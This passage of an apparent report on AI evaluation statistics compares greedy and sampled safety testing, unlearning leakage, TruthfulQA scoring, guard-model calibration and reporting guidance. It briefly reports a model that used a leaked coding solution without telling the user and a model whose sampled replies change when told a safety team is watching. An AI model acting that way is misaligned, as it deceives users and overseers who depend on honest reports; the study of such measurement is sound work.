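| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The Pros had a statistically significant lead in three of the four earlier seasons, but not in either 2026 season. The p-value for summer 2026 was 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points. The true gap could therefore favour the Pros by more than six points, or the bots by almost as much.

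The bots in the summer team were the ten best of 274. A team of all 274 scored −12.1, so the near-tie applies to the best systems, not to AI forecasters in general. Four of the ten Pros also finished above every bot, so individual Pros did better than the team result suggests.

Metaculus also reported that the Pros were ahead in the fourth quarter of 2024 because they gave higher probabilities than the best bot to events that happened and lower ones to events that didn't. Both were well calibrated, so in Murphy's decomposition the Pros' advantage was in resolution. Bot developers could not have closed that gap just by making their systems more or less confident across the board.

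Results in Metaculus's open competition look better for AI. In August, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. There is good evidence that they equal top humans, at least for the best specialised systems on short-term questions. The evidence that they beat top humans is weaker, because their lead on ForecastBench's market questions is well within the margin of error, and the Pros were still very slightly ahead in the latest Metaculus comparison.

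## Single-answer scoring in safety benchmarks

Single-answer scoring works especially poorly for safety tests, because the behavior evaluators are looking for is often not the model's most likely response. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time and refuses otherwise. Many evaluators use *greedy decoding*, in which the model writes its most likely token at every step. If the first few words determine whether the model refuses, it will refuse every time the evaluator runs the test, and the measured rate of harmful replies will be zero.

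Most products instead choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A million independent queries of this kind would then produce about 10,000 harmful replies. If someone makes the same request k times, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.99^k, or about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred.

The first few words of a reply often determine whether the model refuses. In tests for *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals of harmful requests opened with the same phrase. But greedy decoding can also exaggerate a risk. If a model begins with "Sure" 40% of the time, "I'm sorry" 30% and "I can't" 30%, greedy decoding will produce a compliant reply, even though the model refuses most of the time.

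### Asking the same question many times

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. It compared one greedy reply per request with 10,000 sampled replies, using another model to judge which replies were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
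|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look almost equally safe in the first column but are 47 points apart in the second.

The second column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false flag. Olmo's results suggest that the judge was more reliable than that. Even if every flag on Olmo's replies was a mistake, the same error rate would account for flags on only about 18% of requests for the other models. The column also counts a request that produces harm once in 10,000 attempts the same as one that produces it half the time, so it doesn't show how often users would receive harmful replies.

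*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes prompts on which 1% to 10% of a model's sampled replies may be harmful while a test using greedy decoding detects no risk. According to the paper, a model can also behave much the same under greedy decoding whether or not it is told in the prompt that a safety team is watching, while its less likely replies differ a lot between the two cases.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* reports more reassuring results for requests that a model answers harmlessly rather than refuses under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, which makes token choice unusually random, only 0.72% to 1.40% of sampled replies to these requests were harmful. The researchers consider this a low risk, but it would still amount to 7,200 to 14,000 harmful replies per million, although a product would normally use a lower temperature.

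### Testing whether a model has forgotten something

Greedy tests can also make unlearning look more successful than it was. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, examined a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers suggested that it had. Scholten and colleagues then tested each question in three steps:

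1. Sample many answers from the model.
2. Count those that contain the information it should have forgotten.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next answer will leak it, at a chosen level of confidence.

The sampled answers still contained correct replies, and the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The actual rates may be lower, because the bound also depends on the number of samples. If none of n answers leaks anything, the 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 10% for 28 answers and 0.3% for 1,024.

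In another experiment, Scholten and colleagues measured how closely 1,024 answers to a single question matched text the model should have forgotten. Pairs of unlearning methods had the same greedy score but very different spreads of sampled scores. For two methods, the average score over the whole test matched the greedy score, so the greedy answers estimated the average leak fairly well but not the worst leaks.

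The researchers also tested three models on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, and again found that greedy decoding underestimated the risk. They could reduce leaks by training a model to vary its answers less on the topics it should forget. A greedy answer is more informative about such a model because the model gives fewer alternative answers.

### Estimating rare behaviour from small tests

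Sampling thousands of replies to every request takes a lot of compute, and a test set is much smaller than the number of queries a product will receive. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the risk at a larger scale. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. They then track how quickly the highest probability rises as the number of queries grows.

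Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. They found that it often follows

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−b)

where C and b are constants fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Here is an invented example in which a test of 1,000 queries provides the first two rows:

| n | Q(n) | −ln Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% | 13.8 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% | 9.2 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 6.1 |
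| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 4.1 |

The last column falls by a third with each tenfold increase in n. No query in the test had more than a tiny chance of going wrong, but 100,000 similar queries would probably include one with a chance of around 2%.

Low probabilities also add up across queries. If query i has probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

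For 10,000 queries with a probability of one in 10,000 each, this is 63%, although the expected number of failures is exactly one.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Claude models and requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all their tests of this kind, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

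Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, but people trying to misuse a model will adapt. The researchers checked it only up to about a thousandfold increase in scale, well short of the billions of queries that large products receive.

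Angell and colleagues address the first limitation by estimating the probability of any harmful reply. They use *importance sampling*, which draws replies from a modified model that is more likely to misbehave and then corrects for the modification. Each harmful reply counts as

probability under the original model / probability under the modified model

and the estimate is the total divided by the number of replies. Suppose 250 of 500 replies from the modified model are harmful, and each was 5,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate is then 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply at all.

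In the researchers' tests, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most closed models, and its results still depend on the judge.

Angell and colleagues also found that the chance of a harmful reply depends heavily on how a request is worded. They had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. Even a precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond when users word the same request differently.

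### TruthfulQA's two multiple-choice scores

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested models on 817 questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. They mainly used greedy decoding and had people judge the answers. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human. The main trend, that larger models were less truthful, also held for sampled answers, so greedy decoding doesn't seem to have caused it.

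The benchmark also has two multiple-choice scores, both based on the likelihood the model gives to prepared answers. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) defines them as follows:

- **MC1** is the share of questions on which the most likely option is the true one. Each question has a single true option.
- **MC2** is the share of probability on true answers, averaged over questions. Each question can have several true answers.

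For one question, the MC2 score is

MC2 = total probability of true answers / total probability of all listed answers

Take the question of what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The truth is that nothing in particular happens, and the common misconception is that you may get arthritis. Suppose two models divide their probability like this, and MC1 uses the first true answer and both false ones:

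| | True 1 | True 2 | True 3 | False 1 | False 2 | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 30% | 20% | 10% | 35% | 5% | 0 | 60% |
| Model T | 40% | 3% | 2% | 35% | 20% | 1 | 45% |

MC1 favours model T because T's most probable true answer has a higher probability than any false answer. MC2 favours model S because S puts more total probability on the true answers. If the models sampled from these answers, S would give a true answer more often.

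The two scores can also move in opposite directions. *DoLa* (2023) introduced a method that compares the outputs of a model's different layers to make its answers more factual. On LLaMA-33B, it raised MC2 from 49.5% to 62.3% but lowered MC1 from 31.7% to 30.5%, a loss of about ten questions. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison on an 8-bit copy of the same model. MC2 rose again, from 47.1% to 57.7%, but MC1 also rose, from 30.4% to 32.0%. This supports the view in *DoLa* that MC1 is more sensitive to small fluctuations.

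MC2 uses more of the model's probabilities, but it is an improper score that rewards a model for claiming certainty, as does the average probability of the correct answer discussed earlier. A model may therefore have a higher MC2 because it is more truthful, or only because it is more confident in answers that are mostly right.

Researchers don't always define MC2 the same way. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) describes it as the proportion of questions on which the true answers have more total probability than the false ones, which would turn it back into a right-or-wrong score. Models S and T would then score 1 and 0, instead of 60% and 45%.

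TruthfulQA's answer options caused a separate problem. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice test without seeing the questions. In response, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduced a version with one true and one false option. It reported that models got similar results on both versions, so past scores are probably valid. The new version still records only whether the model picked the right option. Log loss on the same two options would be easy to calculate and strictly proper.

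Older results can be rescored this way only if someone kept the probabilities. AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, a Stanford archive, has question-by-question MC1 results for 150 models, but stores each result only as correct or incorrect.

### Classifiers that block harmful content

Many products use a second model, called a *guard model*, to decide whether a user's message or the main model's reply is harmful. Researchers usually report its *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that it flags):

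F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Like accuracy, F1 depends only on which side of a threshold each probability falls. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on twelve datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4 points for user messages and 11.4 for replies, and the models tended to be overconfident.

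WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9 points on messages designed to get around safety training. If F1 was calculated in the usual way for harmful messages, at most 13.4% of the classifications were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate, so the rest would have to come from underconfidence or from a different way of calculating confidence. A reader would need the reliability diagram to know which.

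*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces a guard model, LLaDA-Guard, and compares it with others on both single-answer and probabilistic measures. WildGuard nearly matched LLaDA-Guard on average F1 (84.8% against 84.9%) but did worse on Brier score and log loss. F1 also depends on the threshold. On the ToxicChat dataset, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard was better than LLaDA-Guard at ranking harmful messages above harmless ones, yet its F1 at a 50% threshold was nine points lower. A different threshold would probably have raised its F1.

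Moving the threshold is only possible if the scores vary. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 4.3 points for a guard model that gave only a label, while one that reasoned first gave 99.8% of items a score of zero or one. When at most 1% of harmless items could be flagged, the reasoning model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

### When harmful inputs become rarer

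Test sets often contain far more harmful items than real traffic does. Suppose a guard model flags 90% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones, and these rates stay the same as harmful messages become rarer. For every 100,000 messages, the results are:

| Share of messages that are harmful | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
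| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% | 92% | 92.5% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 26% | 94.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% | 3% | 95.0% |

Accuracy rises slightly as most of the flags become false alarms. In the last two rows, never flagging anything would be more accurate, as with Finley's tornadoes.

Calibration also depends on the proportion of harmful messages. If a model is calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. When only 1% of messages are harmful, the odds are 99 times lower, so the same score means a probability of about 8%. To flag only messages that are more likely harmful than not, the threshold would have to rise from 50% to 99%. *Safety Reconstructed* uses a 50% threshold for all models and notes that the real proportion of harmful messages is often unknown. The researchers would need that proportion to choose a better threshold.

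*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates for each harmful category. It multiplies the category's share of messages in a collection of real conversations by the share of test requests that Claude 3 Haiku did not refuse. The last column below is recalculated from the paper's inputs because two of the published results don't match them.

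| Category | Requests not refused | Share of real messages | Unrefused requests per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The refusal rates are all above 80%, but the last column varies about 800-fold. These are rough estimates, since real messages may be easier or harder to refuse than test requests, and not every non-refusal is harmful. The figures also don't measure severity, and one serious self-harm reply may matter more than many sexual ones.

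### Which safety tests use a proper score

Strictly proper scores seem to be uncommon in safety testing. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) rely only or mainly on the share of outcomes in one of two categories, such as harmful and harmless. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity. The ranked probability score would be a natural choice for these if a model predicted the level.

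| Test | Main measures | Strictly proper scores among them |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (Lin and colleagues) | Truthfulness of greedy answers, share of probability on true answers | None |
| Two-option TruthfulQA | Accuracy | None |
| Guard models (Liu and colleagues) | F1, ECE | None |
| Guard models (*Safety Reconstructed*) | F1, ranking ability, ECE, Brier score, log loss | Brier score, log loss |

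However, a proper score suits only safety tests in which the model makes a prediction. A guard model predicts whether a message is harmful, so an evaluator can compare the probability it assigns with the correct label. A chatbot's reply to a dangerous request isn't a prediction, so the evaluator needs to measure how often the chatbot replies harmfully. Estimating that rate from many samples improves on a greedy test.

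### When a rate at a fixed threshold is enough

A company deciding whether to release a model may need only a pass or a fail. If its rule is that at most one in 10,000 replies to a defined set of requests may be harmful, the harmful-reply rate is the right measure, and a Brier score would not help. Yu and colleagues note that safety engineers also set targets for the probability of a dangerous failure.

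The company would still need about 30,000 sampled replies, none of them harmful, to pass the model with 95% confidence using an upper bound like the one Scholten and colleagues use. If it sampled one reply to each of 313 requests and every reply was harmless, it could conclude only that the rate of harmful replies is probably below 1%. The same number of greedy replies would not bound the rate for sampled replies.

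If a product uses greedy decoding, a greedy test measures what its users will see, at least for the exact requests tested. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* proposes a way to get part of this benefit while keeping the variety of sampled replies. The method first generates the opening of the greedy reply and, if that is a refusal, returns the refusal instead of a sampled reply.

A fixed threshold can also be right for a guard model. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* points out that operators usually allow only a small share of harmless messages to be blocked. Recall at that false-alarm rate is therefore more useful to them than an average over all thresholds. But both rates can change when a developer updates the model the guard depends on, even if the threshold stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a guard as damaged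 if its false-alarm rate at least doubles, or falls by at least half, after such an update. A pass therefore applies only to the version tested, and the operator has to measure both error rates again after each update.

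## What evaluation reports publish and what a fuller report would contain

Accuracy is also the usual measure in published research on classifiers, models that sort cases into categories. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and list the measures in each. Among papers with yes/no classifiers, accuracy appeared in about 56% of those from ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61% from FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, AUC was the most common measure (79%) and accuracy appeared in 34%. Brier scores appeared in fewer than 15% of papers and log loss in fewer than 5%.

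The figures for accuracy and AUC are probably about right. A stronger model reread the papers Haiku had picked out and found the same pattern, and the researchers checked a handful by hand. The counts of proper scores are less certain. Haiku's instructions were to look for Brier scores and log loss, but the form it filled in had no entry for either. The nearest entries were mean squared error, which equals the Brier score on yes/no questions, and cross-entropy, another name for log loss. Papers often mention both as quantities to minimise in training, which a language model could mistake for reported results. The true shares could therefore be higher or lower. The survey also covers only academic papers, so it provides little evidence of how developers report on their language models.

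### Recent reports on leading models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports more than accuracy in places. For AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge described earlier, it charts the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so accuracy alone would have shown only an improvement. Its net score, the share right minus the share wrong, was slightly lower, though the difference was within the error bars.

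Readers also need to know which questions the evaluator used. Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57, while Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, 46 out of 100. Anthropic used the public part of the test and Artificial Analysis used the harder October version, which probably explains much of the gap.

Many of the card's charts have 95% confidence intervals, but its table of contents has no section on calibration. In one honesty test, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution to a coding task and didn't tell the user 70.1% of the time. That was more often than three other Claude models, but Anthropic cautions that the sample was too small for the differences to be statistically significant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, similarly describes a small drop in election-integrity results as "within the margin of error".

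Figures in the same report can come from different settings. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use the models that way, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both choices are sensible, but the two sets of results describe the model at different settings, so someone using it at the highest setting would need separate safety figures.

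### What the guidance asks for

The US standards agency, NIST, published a draft guide to automated benchmarks in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts: choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, but doesn't mention asking models how confident they are.

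The Princeton researchers want NIST to add this, along with calibration, proper scores and a measure of how well confidence separates successes from failures. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, running each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Their measure of reliability includes consistency and the ability to predict failure.

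NIST's *New Report*, from February, introduces a separate publication on the statistics of evaluation. It distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, or how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, or how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The two need different margins of error. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 50% chance on each of another 50. Its accuracy will be around 70%, with these margins at 95% confidence:

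| Runs per question | Margin for these 100 questions | Margin for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8.1 points | ±9.0 points |
| 10 | ±2.6 points | ±4.7 points |
| 100 | ±0.8 points | ±4.0 points |

Repeated runs average out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the randomness in which questions the benchmark contains. NIST also recommends a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty together with each AI system's ability. This method often gives narrower margins of error, though it requires more assumptions, and it can reveal differences that don't show up in an average. For example, a group of models averaged about 83% on both a table-reading test and a formal logic test. On the table-reading test, their results on any one question were more consistent, but their performance varied more from question to question.

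In July, government bodies from nine countries and the European Union completed their network's first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), advises evaluators to balance the number of questions and runs against the cost, and to check the calibration of the grader, which is often another language model. It does not cover the interpretation of results or tests of agents.

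### What the tools can produce

Evaluators can already get a proper score from common software. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared 92 open models on twelve benchmarks, taking some results from a public leaderboard and producing the rest with EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a free program for testing language models. It used the Brier score on four benchmarks where small models struggled to get any answers right, and accuracy-type measures on the other eight. An evaluator who picks the top answer by comparing option likelihoods can calculate the Brier score from those same likelihoods without running the model again. For yes/no forecasts, briertools, a Python package from Flores and colleagues, calculates Brier scores and log loss over a chosen range of decision thresholds.

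Evaluators should also save the models' probabilities, so that others can rescore the results later, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with LaMDA.

### A results table for one benchmark

A fuller report might present two imaginary models on 1,000 four-option questions as follows. Both are right 725 times. Model E gives its top answer a probability of 95% on 500 questions (450 right), 75% on 300 (195 right) and 45% on 200 (80 right). Model G gives its top answer 79% every time. Both spread the remaining probability evenly over the other three options.

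| Entry | Model E | Model G | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with 95% interval | 72.5% (69.7–75.3%) | 72.5% (69.7–75.3%) | How often would the top answer be right on similar questions? |
| Right, wrong, abstained | 725, 275, 0 | 725, 275, 0 | Does the model decline when it doesn't know? |
| Brier score (guessing: 0.750) | 0.405 | 0.455 | How good are the probabilities overall? |
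| Log loss (guessing: 1.386) | 0.812 | 0.902 | Does it give correct answers very low probabilities? |
| Average confidence | 79% | 79% | Is it too confident or not confident enough? |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 6.5 points | 6.5 points | How far is the confidence from the actual success rate? |
| Resolution (maximum 0.199) | 0.038 | 0 | Does confidence help find the wrong answers? |
| Source of probabilities | Token likelihoods, rescaled to the four options | Same | Would users see the same probabilities? |
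| Data for each question | Published | Published | Can readers calculate a score for their own use? |

Accuracy, average confidence and calibration error are identical for E and G. Only the two proper scores and the resolution show that E's confidence is more useful. Someone with time to check 200 answers from E would choose the 200 with 45% confidence and find 120 of its 275 errors. With G, they would have to choose at random and find about 55.

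Calibration error and resolution here concern only the model's confidence in its top answer, so they don't add up to the Brier score in the table, which covers all four options. The scores for guessing are easy to beat, so a report on an updated model should also give the previous version's scores on the same questions.

Publishing data for each question can conflict with keeping a test secret. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of developers training on them. An evaluator could avoid most of this conflict by publishing an identification number for each question, the probability of the correct option, and the other probabilities in descending order. Readers could then recalculate every score in the table without learning the questions or which letter was correct.

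### Closed models and the cost of repeated runs

Without access to option likelihoods, an outside evaluator has to use the model's stated confidence, as Princeton University researchers suggest, or how often it gives each answer. These methods can give different results, so the table has an entry for the source of the probabilities. A developer has the likelihoods for its own model and could publish the scores without releasing the likelihoods.

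Asking a model to state its confidence adds only a line to the prompt, but measuring how often it gives each answer can require many runs. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) ran eleven models up to 80 times on each problem from four mathematics contests. Ranking the models by average accuracy matched the final order after about 27 runs on one contest and 44 on another. Ranking them by pass@k, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts, took about 49 and 70 runs.

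Their method also produces a margin of error. If a model gets a question right in n of N runs, they estimate its chance of success as

(n + 1) / (N + 2)

Ten successes in ten runs give an estimate of 92% instead of 100%, and no successes give 8% instead of zero. These estimates would also prevent the infinite log losses that raw answer frequencies can cause. To save computing time, an evaluator can stop adding runs once the margin of error is narrow enough. However, the margin describes only the contest's own problems, so it will usually be too narrow for claims about mathematics in general.

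Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. This is a cautious rule. If two estimates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping at a gap of about 3.9 standard errors, while the difference would be significant in an ordinary test at 2.8. The rule suits a public leaderboard, where small gaps attract too much attention. Someone choosing between two models could detect smaller differences by comparing their results question by question.

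### Answers and tasks without a list of options

If a model writes its own answer, there is no fixed set of options to give probabilities to. The evaluator can score the model's probability that its answer is right, as Humanity's Last Exam does for calibration. Calibration error, resolution and the yes/no Brier score can still be computed, but they don't show which other answers the model might have given. Someone also has to judge whether a differently worded answer means the same thing as the answer key, usually with the help of another language model.

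The same approach works for agents if "right" means completing the task. Researchers at Princeton University found that most agents couldn't tell which tasks they would complete and which they would fail. The severity of failures also matters more for agents, because returning a result in the wrong format and deleting a company's database each count as one failure. The researchers read full records of customer-service tests and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violations, which the accuracy scores could not have shown.

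Some evaluations have too few tasks for any of these measures. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, used five tasks over ten business days to help judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. A perfectly calibrated model that gave itself an 80% chance on each of five independent tasks would complete all five about a third of the time and look underconfident, so a calibration error would be almost meaningless. With so few tasks, a detailed account of what the model did on each one is more useful.

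### Wrong answer keys

Mistakes in an answer key, like those in Humanity's Last Exam, distort measures of confidence more than they distort accuracy. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to each answer and is right 95% of the time, but 5% of the answers in the key are wrong. The evaluator will mark only about 90% of the model's answers right, so its measured accuracy falls by about a twentieth, while the Brier score of its confidence nearly doubles, from 0.048 to 0.090.

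Princeton University researchers saw this effect in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. When they kept only tasks with verified grading, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own failures. This is a good reason to check the answer keys, and reviewers can use the model's confidence to decide which to check first. For model E, a reviewer could start with the 50 answers that had 95% confidence but were marked wrong. Correcting only those keys would favour the model, so the reviewer should also check a sample of confident answers marked right.

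### Readers who want one number

A buyer comparing ten models may not read a nine-row table for each. Accuracy can remain the headline figure if its interval and one proper score appear next to it. A skill score that measures improvement over guessing is probably the easiest to understand. Based on the Brier score, E's skill is 46% and G's is 39%, which at least indicates that models with equal accuracy are not equally useful.

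A leaderboard could also let readers choose their own penalty for wrong answers and rank the models accordingly. The accuracy a model needs also depends on how it will be used. Researchers at Princeton University point out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work but inadequate when it acts alone.
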